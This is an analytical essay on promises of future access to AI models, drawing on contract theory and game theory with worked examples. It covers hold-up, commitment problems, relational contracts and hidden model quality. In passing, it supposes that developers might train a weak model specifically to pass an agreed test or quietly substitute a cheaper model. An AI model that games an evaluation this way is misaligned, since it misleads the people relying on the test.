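# Credible promises of future access to AI capabilities

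## What does a promise of future AI access consist of, and what can the recipient not see?

A promise of future AI access is a commitment to let another party use or inspect AI models that do not exist yet, in return for something of value today. The promisor is usually a company that develops such models, or a state with power over one. The recipient may be a cloud provider, an investor or a government. It provides money, data centres or chips, or agrees to some restraint, such as not building a rival system. Developers make these promises because frontier models, the most capable of their time, need more capital, electricity and computing hardware than most developers own. A share in future models is often the most valuable thing they can offer. The recipient performs first and has to rely on the promisor to perform later, a situation that economists who study contracts and scholars of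 international relations have analysed at length.

### The parts of a deal

In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Amazon's announcement, Anthropic made a long-term commitment to give customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, access to "future generations" of its models through Bedrock, a service that offers businesses models from several developers. Amazon also received a minority stake, and Anthropic made AWS its primary cloud provider and agreed to train its future models on Amazon's chips.

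Any such deal has four parts: what the recipient gives now, the trigger (the event or condition on which access begins or ends), what the promisor delivers later, and someone who judges whether the trigger has occurred and the delivery was good enough. Amazon's announcement gives an exact maximum for the investment, but describes the delivery only with the phrase "future generations" and the name of the service. The only trigger is the implied one that a new generation exists, so the announcement doesn't specify how soon after training a model must appear on Bedrock, whether every model counts, or when the commitment ends. It also names no judge. The contract itself may well be more specific, since companies seldom print their terms in a press release. But if a contract names no judge, the promisor, here Anthropic, judges by default, because only it knows when it has a model that deserves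 to be called new. The legal notice at the foot of the announcement lists "increased or early accessibility of new features, models, and tools" among the expectations that may not come true, which is a fair description of what Amazon had bought. Lawyers attach such notices to nearly everything a listed company publishes, however, so this is weak evidence of anyone's intent.

Anthropic and Amazon were exact enough about money and machines that an accountant could check the terms. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that, under the terms in Anthropic's 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036 and pay the difference if it falls short. It cannot cancel unless Amazon commits a material breach. Amazon provides up to $15 billion of financing in steps of $5 billion, released as Anthropic reaches specified levels of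 computing capacity. Both companies' promises are less exact about technology that nobody has built. For example, Anthropic has the right to buy future generations of Amazon's Trainium chips "as they become available", in Amazon's words.

The access promise became hard to apply in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity skills. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Bedrock offered it only in Northern Virginia and only to an initial allow-list of organisations, with priority for companies and open-source maintainers whose software much of the internet depends on. Later that year, Claude Fable 5 became generally available, while Claude Mythos 5, which AWS describes as Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity and life sciences, stayed in limited preview. It is debatable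 whether Anthropic had given AWS customers its next generation of models. Amazon did not complain publicly, and AWS presented the caution over Mythos Preview as a joint decision. But the 2023 wording would also have allowed a much less friendly restriction.

States make similar deals in looser terms. According to *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has a framework agreement with Saudi Arabia and Humain, which is owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. The partners are to build data centres in the kingdom, including a 500-megawatt one that will rely on Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). xAI is also to deploy its Grok models nationwide, for "every public and private entity". The announcement doesn't specify a model version, a date, who judges whether the promise has been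 kept, or who pays for what. Its wording would allow xAI to provide only the 2025 version of Grok or every new version on the day of its release.

Even a state that hosts the data centres where a model is trained can have no more claim on the model than any other customer. GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* reports that when Trinidad and Tobago signed data centre agreements with American technology companies, critics asked almost immediately what the country was getting in return. The announcement offered over 5,000 jobs. Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO that a developer can train a model almost anywhere and then run it somewhere else, closer to its users.

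### Forms of access, and which of them the promisor can take back

The strongest form of access is a copy of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model, and the promisor cannot recall them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, mentions that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and no developer could get those copies back. A contract may require a recipient to delete its copy, but the promisor then has to trust that the recipient has done so. Weights also become outdated, and a copy of this year's model gives the recipient no right to next year's.

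A licence is a legal permission to use a model, adapt it or sell products built on it. The promisor can end it on whatever terms the contract allows. A recipient that also holds the weights then loses the legal permission, but is still technically able to do everything it did before. Access through the developer's servers is the easiest form to withdraw, because the developer keeps the weights and the recipient sends requests over a network. The developer can refuse those requests, slow them down, raise the price or change the model that answers them at any time. With Bedrock, the requests go through Amazon's service, but a customer still cannot use Mythos without being on the allow-list.

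Early testing lets the recipient examine a model before its release but usually gives no access afterwards. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Testers keep what they learn, but they need new permission for each new model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models on a voluntary basis, did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 after the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of a Politico story.

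Clare and colleagues list technical training, datasets and information about how to train models among the things a leading state or company could share. Know-how cannot be taken back, because engineers cannot unlearn a training method. Unlike a copy of the weights, it also helps them build the next model. This makes it valuable to a state that wants its own industry, and the developer gives up correspondingly more by sharing it. Clare and colleagues also discuss sharing the profits of AI. This is not a form of access, but a recipient might prefer it because it could spend the money as it liked.

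Promisors have an obvious reason to favour forms of access they can withdraw, and it is sometimes a legitimate one. Clare and colleagues point out that leading states could make access conditional on common safety standards, and such a condition has little force if the access cannot end. The ability to withdraw access also gives a leading state influence over recipients who depend on it, and Clare and colleagues warn that some sharing arrangements create such dependencies.

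### Four things the recipient does not know

Even with the best possible contract, the recipient may not know whether the trigger for access has been met if that trigger is a level of capability rather than a calendar date. The developer runs the tests on its own machines and can put off the test that would show it had reached that level. The best-known case is the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft, in which important rights long depended on the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

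The recipient also doesn't know how good the promisor's best model is. Developers work with models internally before outsiders hear of them, and may never release some of them. Amazon is about as well placed as any recipient, but its position would not by itself let it know how an unreleased model performs. It supplies many of the machines Anthropic trains on, so it can infer something from the computing load, and Anthropic has warned investors that its cloud partners have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. But Amazon's shares carry no votes, and according to Mint it has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board.

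The recipient may also be unable to tell whether the model delivered is the one promised. Someone who uses a model through servers sees just the text it returns. The developer could substitute a smaller model that is cheaper to run, or add safeguards that block some requests, and the user would notice only that the answers seemed somewhat worse, which also happens by chance. AWS listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under separate names, so its customers knew which one they were getting, but a silent substitution would be harder to catch. A recipient that holds the weights has a copy that stays the same and can test it as often as it likes, but still cannot tell whether the developer withheld a better model.

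All of these are information problems. The developer has private information, meaning that it knows something the recipient does not, and better inspection would help. Whether the developer will still want to deliver when the time comes is a different matter. A recipient with a perfect view of the developer's laboratory might learn from it only that the developer was about to break its word. This is a commitment problem: a promise from which both sides would gain fails because the promisor will later prefer to break it. (A developer may also want to deliver and be forbidden to, as Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, recount of the export controls that reportedly covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from 12 to 30 June 2026.)

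Research on cooperation between people, states and AI systems also separates information problems from commitment problems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) treats understanding the other party and making credible commitments as separate abilities. In one of its examples, governments agree to share supplies in a pandemic, then come under great pressure to break the agreement when one occurs. Better knowledge of the disease would not remove that pressure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) likewise lists information asymmetries and commitment problems as distinct sources of risk, but notes that its categories can overlap. These two overlap in access deals. If a recipient cannot tell whether a model is late because training went badly or because the developer is holding it back, it does not know when to retaliate, so the developer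 risks less by acting in bad faith.

### Observable and verifiable

A recipient may know it has been cheated and still be unable to do anything about it. In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements, a fact is observable if both parties to the deal see it, and verifiable if a party can prove it to an outsider who can enforce the deal, such as a court or an arbitrator.

Suppose a ministry has a contract for "frontier" access and has used a model through a developer's servers for a year. Its engineers work alongside the developer's, and both teams know the model is second-rate because the developer's own staff use a plainly better one for the same work. The ministry sues. The developer presents tests on which the delivered model does well, and the ministry presents others on which it does badly. The judge has no access to the better model and no agreed measure of "frontier",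 and so has no good ground for choosing between them. The shortfall is observable, since both parties can see it, but not verifiable, since the ministry cannot prove it in court. Whether Anthropic has spent $110 billion with AWS by April 2036 is both observable and verifiable, because the total can be checked against invoices. A test score that the developer has shown to nobody is neither observable to the ministry nor verifiable in court.

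Verifiability helps the recipient only if an outsider has the power to enforce the promise, and some deals have no such outsider. Australia's memorandum of understanding with Anthropic is not legally binding, as AAP noted, so Australia would have no claim in court even if it could prove a breach.

### A worked example

A numerical example shows the commitment problem. Suppose a state can spend 10 units, say billions of dollars, on data centres that would be worth 20 to a developer. In return, the developer promises access to its next model. That access would be worth 30 to the state and would cost the developer 12 in lost advantage, perhaps because the state's own firms could then compete with it. The state has to move first because the developer needs the data centres to build the model. No court will enforce the promise, and the two will never deal with each other again.

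| Outcome | State | Developer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State invests, developer keeps the promise | 30 − 10 = 20 | 20 − 12 = 8 | 28 |
| State invests, developer breaks the promise | −10 | 20 | 10 |

Both sides prefer a kept promise to no deal. Game theorists predict what they will do by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working back to the first. By the time the model is ready, the developer has the data centres whether or not it delivers access. It gets 8 if it delivers and 20 if it does not, so it does not deliver. The state can foresee this, so it keeps its money rather than lose 10. Together they miss out on a gain of 28, of which the developer would have received 8. The developer would therefore gladly give up its freedom to break the promise if it could.

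If the state thinks the developer will keep its word with probability *p*, its average gain from investing is 20*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 10, which is positive once *p* exceeds one third. But nothing in the table justifies any *p* above zero, so the state's confidence would have to come from something outside the table, such as damages. If a court made the developer pay more than 12 for a breach, delivering would become the better choice and the state could safely invest, provided that the breach was verifiable. Without damages, the deal fails even though both sides know every number and see whether access arrives, so a lack of information is not the cause.

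The promise fails because delivery costs the developer 12. If delivery earned it 3 instead, the developer would have 23 by delivering and 20 by withholding, so no court would need to enforce the promise. Anthropic gains from delivering Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Sales through those companies brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times, so it would lose money by keeping Claude off their platforms. How long such a gain lasts is less certain. In the same filing, Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and supplying them costs Anthropic more as they compete with it more.

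## Why might a sincere promise be broken when the time comes?

A developer can promise future access in good faith and still prefer to break the promise when the model is ready. By then the recipient has paid and has less to bargain with than when it made the deal.

### What the recipient gives up by paying first

In the worked example the developer either delivered or refused, but it would often do better to demand a further fee for delivering. Suppose the state has spent its 10 on data centres and the developer has trained its model on them. Delivery costs the developer 12 and access is worth 30 to the state, so both gain from any fee between 12 and 30. If they settle on the midpoint, 21, the state ends up with 30 − 21 − 10 = −1 and the developer with 20 + 21 − 12 = 29. The state is right to pay by then, because refusing would leave it with −10, but it would have done better never to build.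 If it foresees the second demand, it keeps its money, and the gain of 28 is lost just as it was when the developer refused outright.

An investment made for one partner earns more with that partner than with anyone else, and once the investor has spent the money, the partner can demand some or all of the difference. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the classic account in 1978. Oliver Williamson called the change in the investor's position a "fundamental transformation". Several developers may compete for a state's data centres before the state signs, but after it has built them to one developer's requirements, it faces a single customer.

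A complete contract would rule out the second demand, but nobody can write one for a model that doesn't exist yet. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked who should own the assets when a contract has gaps, since the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Suppose the state keeps ownership of the data centres, and the developer gets a value of 10 from training the model there and another 10 from running it there afterwards. When the model is ready, the state can threaten to lock the developer out. The two then bargain over the remaining 10 as well as the 30 − 12 = 18 from access, which makes 28 in all. An even split gives each of them 14, so the state gains 4 after its outlay of 10, which makes building worthwhile.

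The state's threat has force only while the developer still needs the machines. If all the value came from training, owning them would add nothing and the state would be back at −1. Heather West told GZERO that developers can train a model in one place and run it in another, which weakens a host country's threat. A developer can also become dependent on the company that supplies its machines. Anthropic agreed to train its models on Amazon's chips, and software written for one kind of chip takes work to move to another, so Amazon has some hold over Anthropic too.

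Governments have more often gained from hold-up than lost from it. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, described the "obsolescing bargain". A country that wants a mine offers a foreign company generous terms because the company can still go elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it, and the government raises taxes, demands a share of ownership or nationalises the mine. In an access deal, the state's bargaining position depends on who paid for the assets that cannot be moved. If a foreign developer builds data centres at its own expense, the host government's position strengthens as construction proceeds. If the government pays for them in return for future models, the developer's position strengthens instead. xAI and Saudi Arabia have not announced who pays for what, so it is hard to tell which will have the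 stronger position later.

Vernon's argument also applies better to a mining company than to a supplier of new technology. A government can run a mine without the company that dug it, but a model becomes outdated, and only the developer can provide the next one. A developer that keeps improving its models is therefore partly protected against its host government, while a recipient that has already paid is more exposed to a broken promise.

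### Shifts in power too large to compensate

Hold-up need not prevent a deal, because the developer could make up for its later advantage by treating the recipient very well at the start. Political scientists have studied whether such compensation can be sufficient in the case of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over and some peaceful division would leave both better off. One of his answers was that a state that expects to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this problem rules out every possible bargain, even if both sides know everything about each other.

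In Powell's model, two parties divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. Neither can bind itself to a future division. Each can at any time use its power to lock in a share for good, but doing so destroys part of the total. For states, that means war. A recipient of AI access might instead commit its data centres to a rival developer or build a national model, which is wasteful but frees it from relying on the promise. Call the party whose power is growing party 1 (here, the developer) and the other party 2 (the recipient). Agreement breaks down if

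d·M₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where

- d is the discount factor, the weight each party gives to next period's gains against this period's;
- B is the present value of everything there is to divide, now and in all later periods, which comes to 1/(1 − d);
- M₁(t) is what the rising party can lock in for itself today, and M₁(t+1) what it will be able to lock in next period;
- M₂(t) is what the declining party can lock in today.

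The left side measures how much the rising party's position improves in one period. The right side is the surplus from agreement, which is what the two would have together beyond what each could secure alone.

The condition follows from the best offer the rising party can make. It can hand over all of today's benefit, which is 1. It can also promise later payments, but nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less than M₁(t+1) next period, because it could take M₁(t+1) then instead. Its best credible offer is therefore 1 + d[B − M₁(t+1)]. If the declining party can lock in more than that today, it will do so.

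With a discount factor of 0.9, B is 10. Suppose the developer could lock in 3 today and the state 4, leaving a surplus of 3. If the next model raises the developer's figure to 8, the left side is 0.9 × 8 − 3 = 4.2, which exceeds the surplus, so the deal fails. The developer's best credible offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the state can get 4 elsewhere. If the model raises the developer's figure only to 6, the best offer is worth 4.6 and a deal is possible. The speed of the increase also matters. If the developer's figure rose from 3 to 8 over five periods, one unit at a time, the developer could give the state the whole benefit in the early periods, while that figure was still low. Its best offer would then be worth about 5.3, enough for a deal provided that the state's alternatives got worse over the same time.

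Powell applies the condition to Fearon's case of preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival becomes stronger. For very patient states, war follows if Δ(1 − f) > f, where Δ is the coming increase in the rising state's chance of winning and f is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough to lead to war.

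This can happen without any misunderstanding. Powell notes that Britain was very uncertain about Hitler's aims in the 1930s, but became more willing to fight as it learned more about them. It lost hope that any acceptable concession would satisfy him. A recipient that could see everything in the developer's laboratory could pull out for the same reason.

Powell argues that two states that want something they cannot divide could award it by a lottery with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting. Powell therefore rejects indivisibility as the explanation and points instead to the fact that nothing forces the loser to accept the result. Only one party can have the leading AI model, and the same problem would arise if two countries agreed to draw lots for it.

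How much of this applies to AI depends on how fast power shifts. Monteiro and Debs (2018) write in *An Economic Theory of War* that large and rapid economic shifts in power are exceedingly rare. AI would be an exception if a state developed superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and gained a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this would require an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap, because other states could keep pace with gradual progress. Powell's condition is thus a weak objection to deals about the next ordinary generation of models, but a strong one to deals about a model that both sides expect to settle the race.

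### When repeated dealing keeps the promise

The main reply to all this is that companies and states usually deal with each other more than once. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002) studies relational contracts, which are informal agreements sustained by the value of the future relationship. The economist Halac defines such a contract as self-enforcing if the parties would rather honour it and continue than break it and end the relationship. The value of the relationship therefore limits what each party can credibly promise.

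Suppose the state and the developer repeat their exchange with every generation of models. In each period the state invests 10, the developer delivers, and the developer gains 8. If it ever withholds access, the state never invests again. By withholding, the developer saves the 12 that delivery would cost, but it loses 8 in every later period. A gain of 8 next period is worth 8d today, the one after that 8d², and so on, which adds up to 8d/(1 − d). The developer keeps its promise if

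12 ≤ 8d/(1 − d)

or, after multiplying out, 12 ≤ 20d. The discount factor must be at least 0.6. More generally, if breaking the promise saves C now and loses G in every later period, the promise holds when d is at least C/(C + G).

| Situation | Saved now by breaking | Lost in each later period | Lowest discount factor at which the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |
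| Ordinary model, developer half as dependent on the state | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Decisive model | 60 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Decisive model, developer half as dependent on the state | 60 | 4 | 0.94 |
| Developer no longer needs the state | 12 or 60 | 0 | None |

A decisive model, one that put its owner far ahead of every competitor, would be much more costly to share, and the table uses a one-time cost of 60. A patient developer might keep its promise even then. But a developer that no longer needs the state's data centres loses nothing by breaking the promise, however patient it is. The state can still offer to buy access, but it faces the same hold-up problem because the developer sets the price.

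The discount factor reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next period. A developer that values next year's money at 95% of this year's, and sees a 60% chance of still dealing with the state by then, has a discount factor of 0.57 and breaks the promise. Repeated dealing also fails to sustain the promise if both sides know which exchange will be the last. The developer has no reason to deliver in that exchange, so the state will not pay for it. The developer then has nothing to lose by failing to deliver in the exchange before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange, back to the first.

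A bonus payable on delivery can make the requirement easier to meet. Suppose the state offers a bonus of 6. If the developer withholds access, it now saves only 6, because it forgoes the bonus, and it loses 14 in every later period instead of 8. The required discount factor falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The state is now tempted too, because it could take delivery and refuse to pay the bonus. It would also save 6 and lose 14 in every later period, so it faces the same threshold. No other bonus would lower the threshold for both parties any further. Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) proves the general result that, for the promises to be credible, the total the parties could gain by breaking them cannot exceed the discounted future value of the relationship to both parties, here 28 per period, however they divide it.

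Smaller, more frequent exchanges also help. A developer with a yearly discount factor of 0.5 would break a yearly deal. But its discount factor over three months is about 0.84, so it would keep the deal if the state's payments and the developer's deliveries were split into equal quarterly parts. Access through servers is easy to divide this way because either side can stop at any time. A copy of the weights is harder to divide because it arrives all at once, and the same might be true of a decisive model.

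The table and these remedies assume that the state carries out its threat. It may not want to, since it gives up a gain of 20 in every period in which it refuses to deal. If everyone expects it to return after missing one exchange, the developer loses only 8d, which is less than 12 for any d, so the threat does not deter it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a two-period refusal is enough to deter the developer, because it loses 7.2 + 6.5 = 13.7. The state therefore does not have to refuse forever, but it does have to go without new models for a while, which becomes harder as its ministries and companies come to depend on them.

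Other customers can add to the punishment. If a developer serves five states on the same terms and all of them would leave after a breach against any one, cheating a single state saves the developer 12 but loses it 40 a period, so a discount factor of 0.23 is enough to prevent it. But the developer could break all five promises on the same day, which would save it 60 for the same loss of 40 a period and return the required discount factor to 0.6. This is most likely to happen when a decisive model arrives, because the developer would then have the same reason to withhold access from everyone.

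Repeated dealing is thus a good explanation for why Anthropic keeps supplying Claude through the cloud companies, as long as they bring in so much of its revenue. Baker and colleagues add that merging two companies changes each side's temptation to break an informal promise, so a merger can itself protect the relationship. Amazon owns a minority stake in Anthropic but has not merged with it.

### When a longer future makes matters worse

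Patience always helps in the table, but it can hurt if power is shifting, because a patient recipient also cares more about the later periods in which it will be weak. Tingley tested this in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) by having 72 students play a version of Fearon's model for money in a laboratory.

The computer paired the students anonymously. In each period, player A proposed how to divide a resource worth 1, and player B accepted or rejected the offer. If B rejected it, both paid 0.2 and the computer held a lottery, whose winner received the whole resource in every remaining period. Player A had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70% chance from the second period on, so B knew its position was about to worsen. After each period, the game continued with probability 0.3 for half of the students and 0.7 for the others, and this probability acts as the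 discount factor.

According to the theory, B should reject every possible first offer if d·p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)², where d is the continuation probability, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is the cost of the lottery to B. When d is 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so B should reject even an offer of the entire resource. When d is 0.3, the left side is negative, and B should accept an offer of about 0.73.

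Each student played every other student in the session, then the cycle repeated. In the second cycle, B rejected 63% of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51% when it was not, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.08, one-sided). The gap was much clearer for generous offers giving B at least 0.7, which B rejected 61% of the time when the game was likely to continue and 35% when it was not (p < 0.01).

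The theory predicts that B rejects every offer in the long game and accepts good offers in the short one, but the students' rejection rates in the two games were much closer together than that. In the first cycle, the overall rates were almost equal, at 54% and 55%. Tingley attributes the later gap to learning, which is plausible because the students' average offer in the short game also rose from 0.56 to 0.63, towards the predicted 0.73. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size, and students playing for small sums are an imperfect model of governments. *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems* (2017), which reports two further laboratory experiments, also found that people reject offers when they expect the other side's power to grow.

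A long relationship protects a promise only while the parties still need each other about as much as before. If a state expects to depend on one developer for decades and to have less to offer the developer each year, the length of the relationship is a reason to demand more at the start or not enter the relationship.

### Whether the promisor will still want the same things

Fearon and Powell assume that each side's aims stay the same while its power changes. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, drop that assumption. They study a promise the United States might make to its adversaries not to use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. A state with such an advantage could get its way in every contest of power and keep that position indefinitely. An adversary that doesn't believe the promise might start a preventive war.

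Patell and Guest give two reasons for disbelieving such a promise, one of which is the power shift problem. A country's conduct and incentives while others can still hurt it are poor evidence of how it would act once it is far stronger and they cannot. Penalties also lose their force. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination, and if AI makes the country vastly richer, a sum that looks enormous now may later be trivial. They raise the same worry about costly signals and assets in escrow.

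The type shift problem is that the promisor's intentions may change, either because new people take charge or because the same people want different things once they have the power to get them. In the model, the adversary refrains from war only if p ≤ c/V_B, where p is the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive, c is the adversary's loss from a preventive war, and V_B is its loss if the leader comes to dominate it. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the adversary tolerates at most a 10% chance that the leader turns aggressive, and few governments could give that assurance about their successors.

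An ordinary access deal can be worthwhile even when the promise is much more likely to be broken, because the recipient has less to lose. The state in the worked example can accept up to a two-thirds chance that a new chief executive or new owners will break the promise. A wasted data centre would lose it money, but a state that has given up its own AI programme in return for access may lose its protection as well.

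Uncertainty makes reassurance easier, according to Patell and Guest, because an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use it to destroy other states. Suppose an adversary sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States is about to get it, which makes the overall chance 25%. If domination is again ten times as bad as war, the adversary can tolerate a 40% chance that the United States would turn aggressive, instead of the 10% it could tolerate if the advantage were certain. The promise may also not need to last forever, since the adversary may expect to catch up. This is a good reason not to treat the hardest case as the normal one, but reassurance could become harder again. If evidence accumulates that the advantage is real and close, the tolerable risk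 falls back towards 10%, and by then the United States may be less willing to offer guarantees.

A state can gain from investing in return for a promise of access that it knows has an exception, provided access is worth enough in the cases where the promise would be kept. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the next model will be decisive, and both sides know that the developer would then withhold it. If access is worth 30 whether or not the model is decisive, the state expects to gain 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 from investing, so it goes ahead. Now suppose access to an ordinary model is worth only 5 and access to a decisive one 255. The average is still 30, but the state would receive access only when it was worth 5. Its expected gain from investing would then be 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −5.5, so it would be right not to invest.

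## How does hidden information about future models change the bargain?

Even if developers always kept their promises, a recipient would not know how good the next model would be. The developer might have a fairly good idea from early test results. That difference alone can prevent a deal that would benefit both.

Akerlof explained the problem with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers know whether their cars are good and buyers do not, so good and bad cars ("lemons") sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. Buyers then expect worse cars and pay even less. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p*, owners sell only cars with a quality below *p*, and the average quality of those cars is *p*/2.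 They are worth ¾*p* on average to buyers, so nobody buys at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

### A strong or a weak model

Suppose the worked example involves no data centres and the state pays money for access to the developer's next model. The developer already knows whether the model is strong or weak, but the state knows only the odds.

| Next model | Probability | Worth of access to the state | Cost to the developer | Joint gain from a deal |
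|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1/3 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Weak | 2/3 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Access is worth 20 to the state on average, so the state will pay at most 20 when it cannot judge the model. A developer with a strong model would lose 4 at that price and refuses. The state can infer that any developer willing to accept 20 has a weak model, so it offers at most 10. Developers with weak models still sell access, but when the model is strong there is no deal and the two sides miss a joint gain of 16. Their average joint gain is half of the 10.7 they could have had.

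The deal would have succeeded if the two sides had signed before the developer knew the result. Delivery costs the developer 9.3 on average, so both would have accepted a price of 15. Akerlof likewise found that trade resumes once both sides have the same estimate of quality. Agreements like Amazon's in 2023, which covered generations of Claude that nobody had trained yet, have this advantage. But signing early also makes the commitment problem worse, because a developer that sells at 15 and then finds it has a strong model must deliver something that costs it 24.

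Actual buyers don't always behave as Akerlof would expect. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had participants do tasks such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, either alone or by delegating the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. With no information about quality, participants used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not a second measure of quality, was enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Even participants who saw both measures delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. A state might therefore buy a weak model at the price of a strong one where Akerlof would expect it to walk away. But the participants had no advisers and no seller set prices, so the experiment is better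 evidence about buyers' mistakes than about whether a market would collapse.

### Paying only for a model that passes a test

Akerlof mentions guarantees as one remedy, because they move the risk from the buyer to the seller. Suppose the state promises to pay 30 if the delivered model passes an agreed test, and nothing otherwise. A developer with a strong model gains 30 − 24 = 6 and the state gains 40 − 30 = 10. A developer with a weak model doesn't sign, because it would spend 2 and receive nothing. The state can offer it a separate contract that pays 6 without any test, which leaves each side 4 better off. A developer with a strong model won't take that contract, because 6 doesn't cover its cost of 24. Each developer therefore reveals the strength of its model by the contract it chooses, and the two sides get the whole gain from trade.

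This works only if the test is verifiable. If the developer ran the test itself and no court could check the result, a developer with a weak model would report a pass and collect 30. The state would be tempted to deny that a strong model had passed.

The test can be imperfect. Suppose that a strong model passes with probability *s* and a weak one with probability *w*, and that the state pays *T* for a pass. A developer with a strong model signs if *sT* is at least 24. A developer with a weak model prefers the contract without a test if *wT* − 2 is at most 4, or *wT* is at most 6. Some payment satisfies both conditions only if a strong model is at least four times as likely to pass as a weak one. If the state pays 10 for a weak model instead of 6, the strong model needs to be only 2.4 times as likely to pass. Paying well for ordinary models thus makes a rougher test good enough. Training a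 weak model specifically for the test raises *w*, which is a reason to keep the questions secret until the day. (Testing a model without handing it over raises difficulties of its own.)

### Why assurances carry little information

It would be cheaper for the developer simply to tell the state what it has. But a developer with a weak model would also say that its model was strong, since it wants the higher price too, so the state learns nothing from the statement. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an informed party can convey when its words cost nothing and nobody can check them, which economists call cheap talk. They found that it reports only a range in which the truth lies. With closer preferences, communication can be more informative. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem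 stands.)

In a standard example, a model's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the state wants to build data centres of a size equal to that quality. The developer wants them larger by 0.1. It can credibly report only whether the quality is below or above 0.3. The state responds to "below" by building 0.15 and to "above" by building 0.65, the middle of each range. A developer with a model of exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it doesn't mind which it gets. A developer with a worse model prefers the smaller data centres, and one with a better model prefers the larger ones, so neither has a reason to lie. If the developer wanted only 0.02 more than the state, it could distinguish as many as five ranges, but if it wanted at least 0.25 more, it could convey nothing.

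A developer's claims about a model's value are therefore less credible than its forecasts of how much computing power it will need, at least if it shares the loss when machines sit idle. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to AWS gives it a reason not to exaggerate its needs, although it may still want more capacity than Amazon would choose to build.

### Why developers do not disclose everything

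Evidence is more useful than assurances. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from a second approach, in which the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie. Disclosing a test result that an independent laboratory has confirmed comes close to the second case. That approach began in 1981 with work by Paul Milgrom and with Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality*. Its original conclusion was that the informed party reveals everything.

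Suppose access to a model is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 40, the developer can prove the value at no cost, and the state pays whatever it believes the access is worth. If every developer kept silent, the state would pay 20, the average. Any developer whose model was worth more than 20 would then prove it. The state would infer that the developers who stayed silent had models worth less than 20, and pay them 10. Those with models worth more than 10 would then prove it too, and this process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only developers with the least valuable models had nothing to gain by proving their value.

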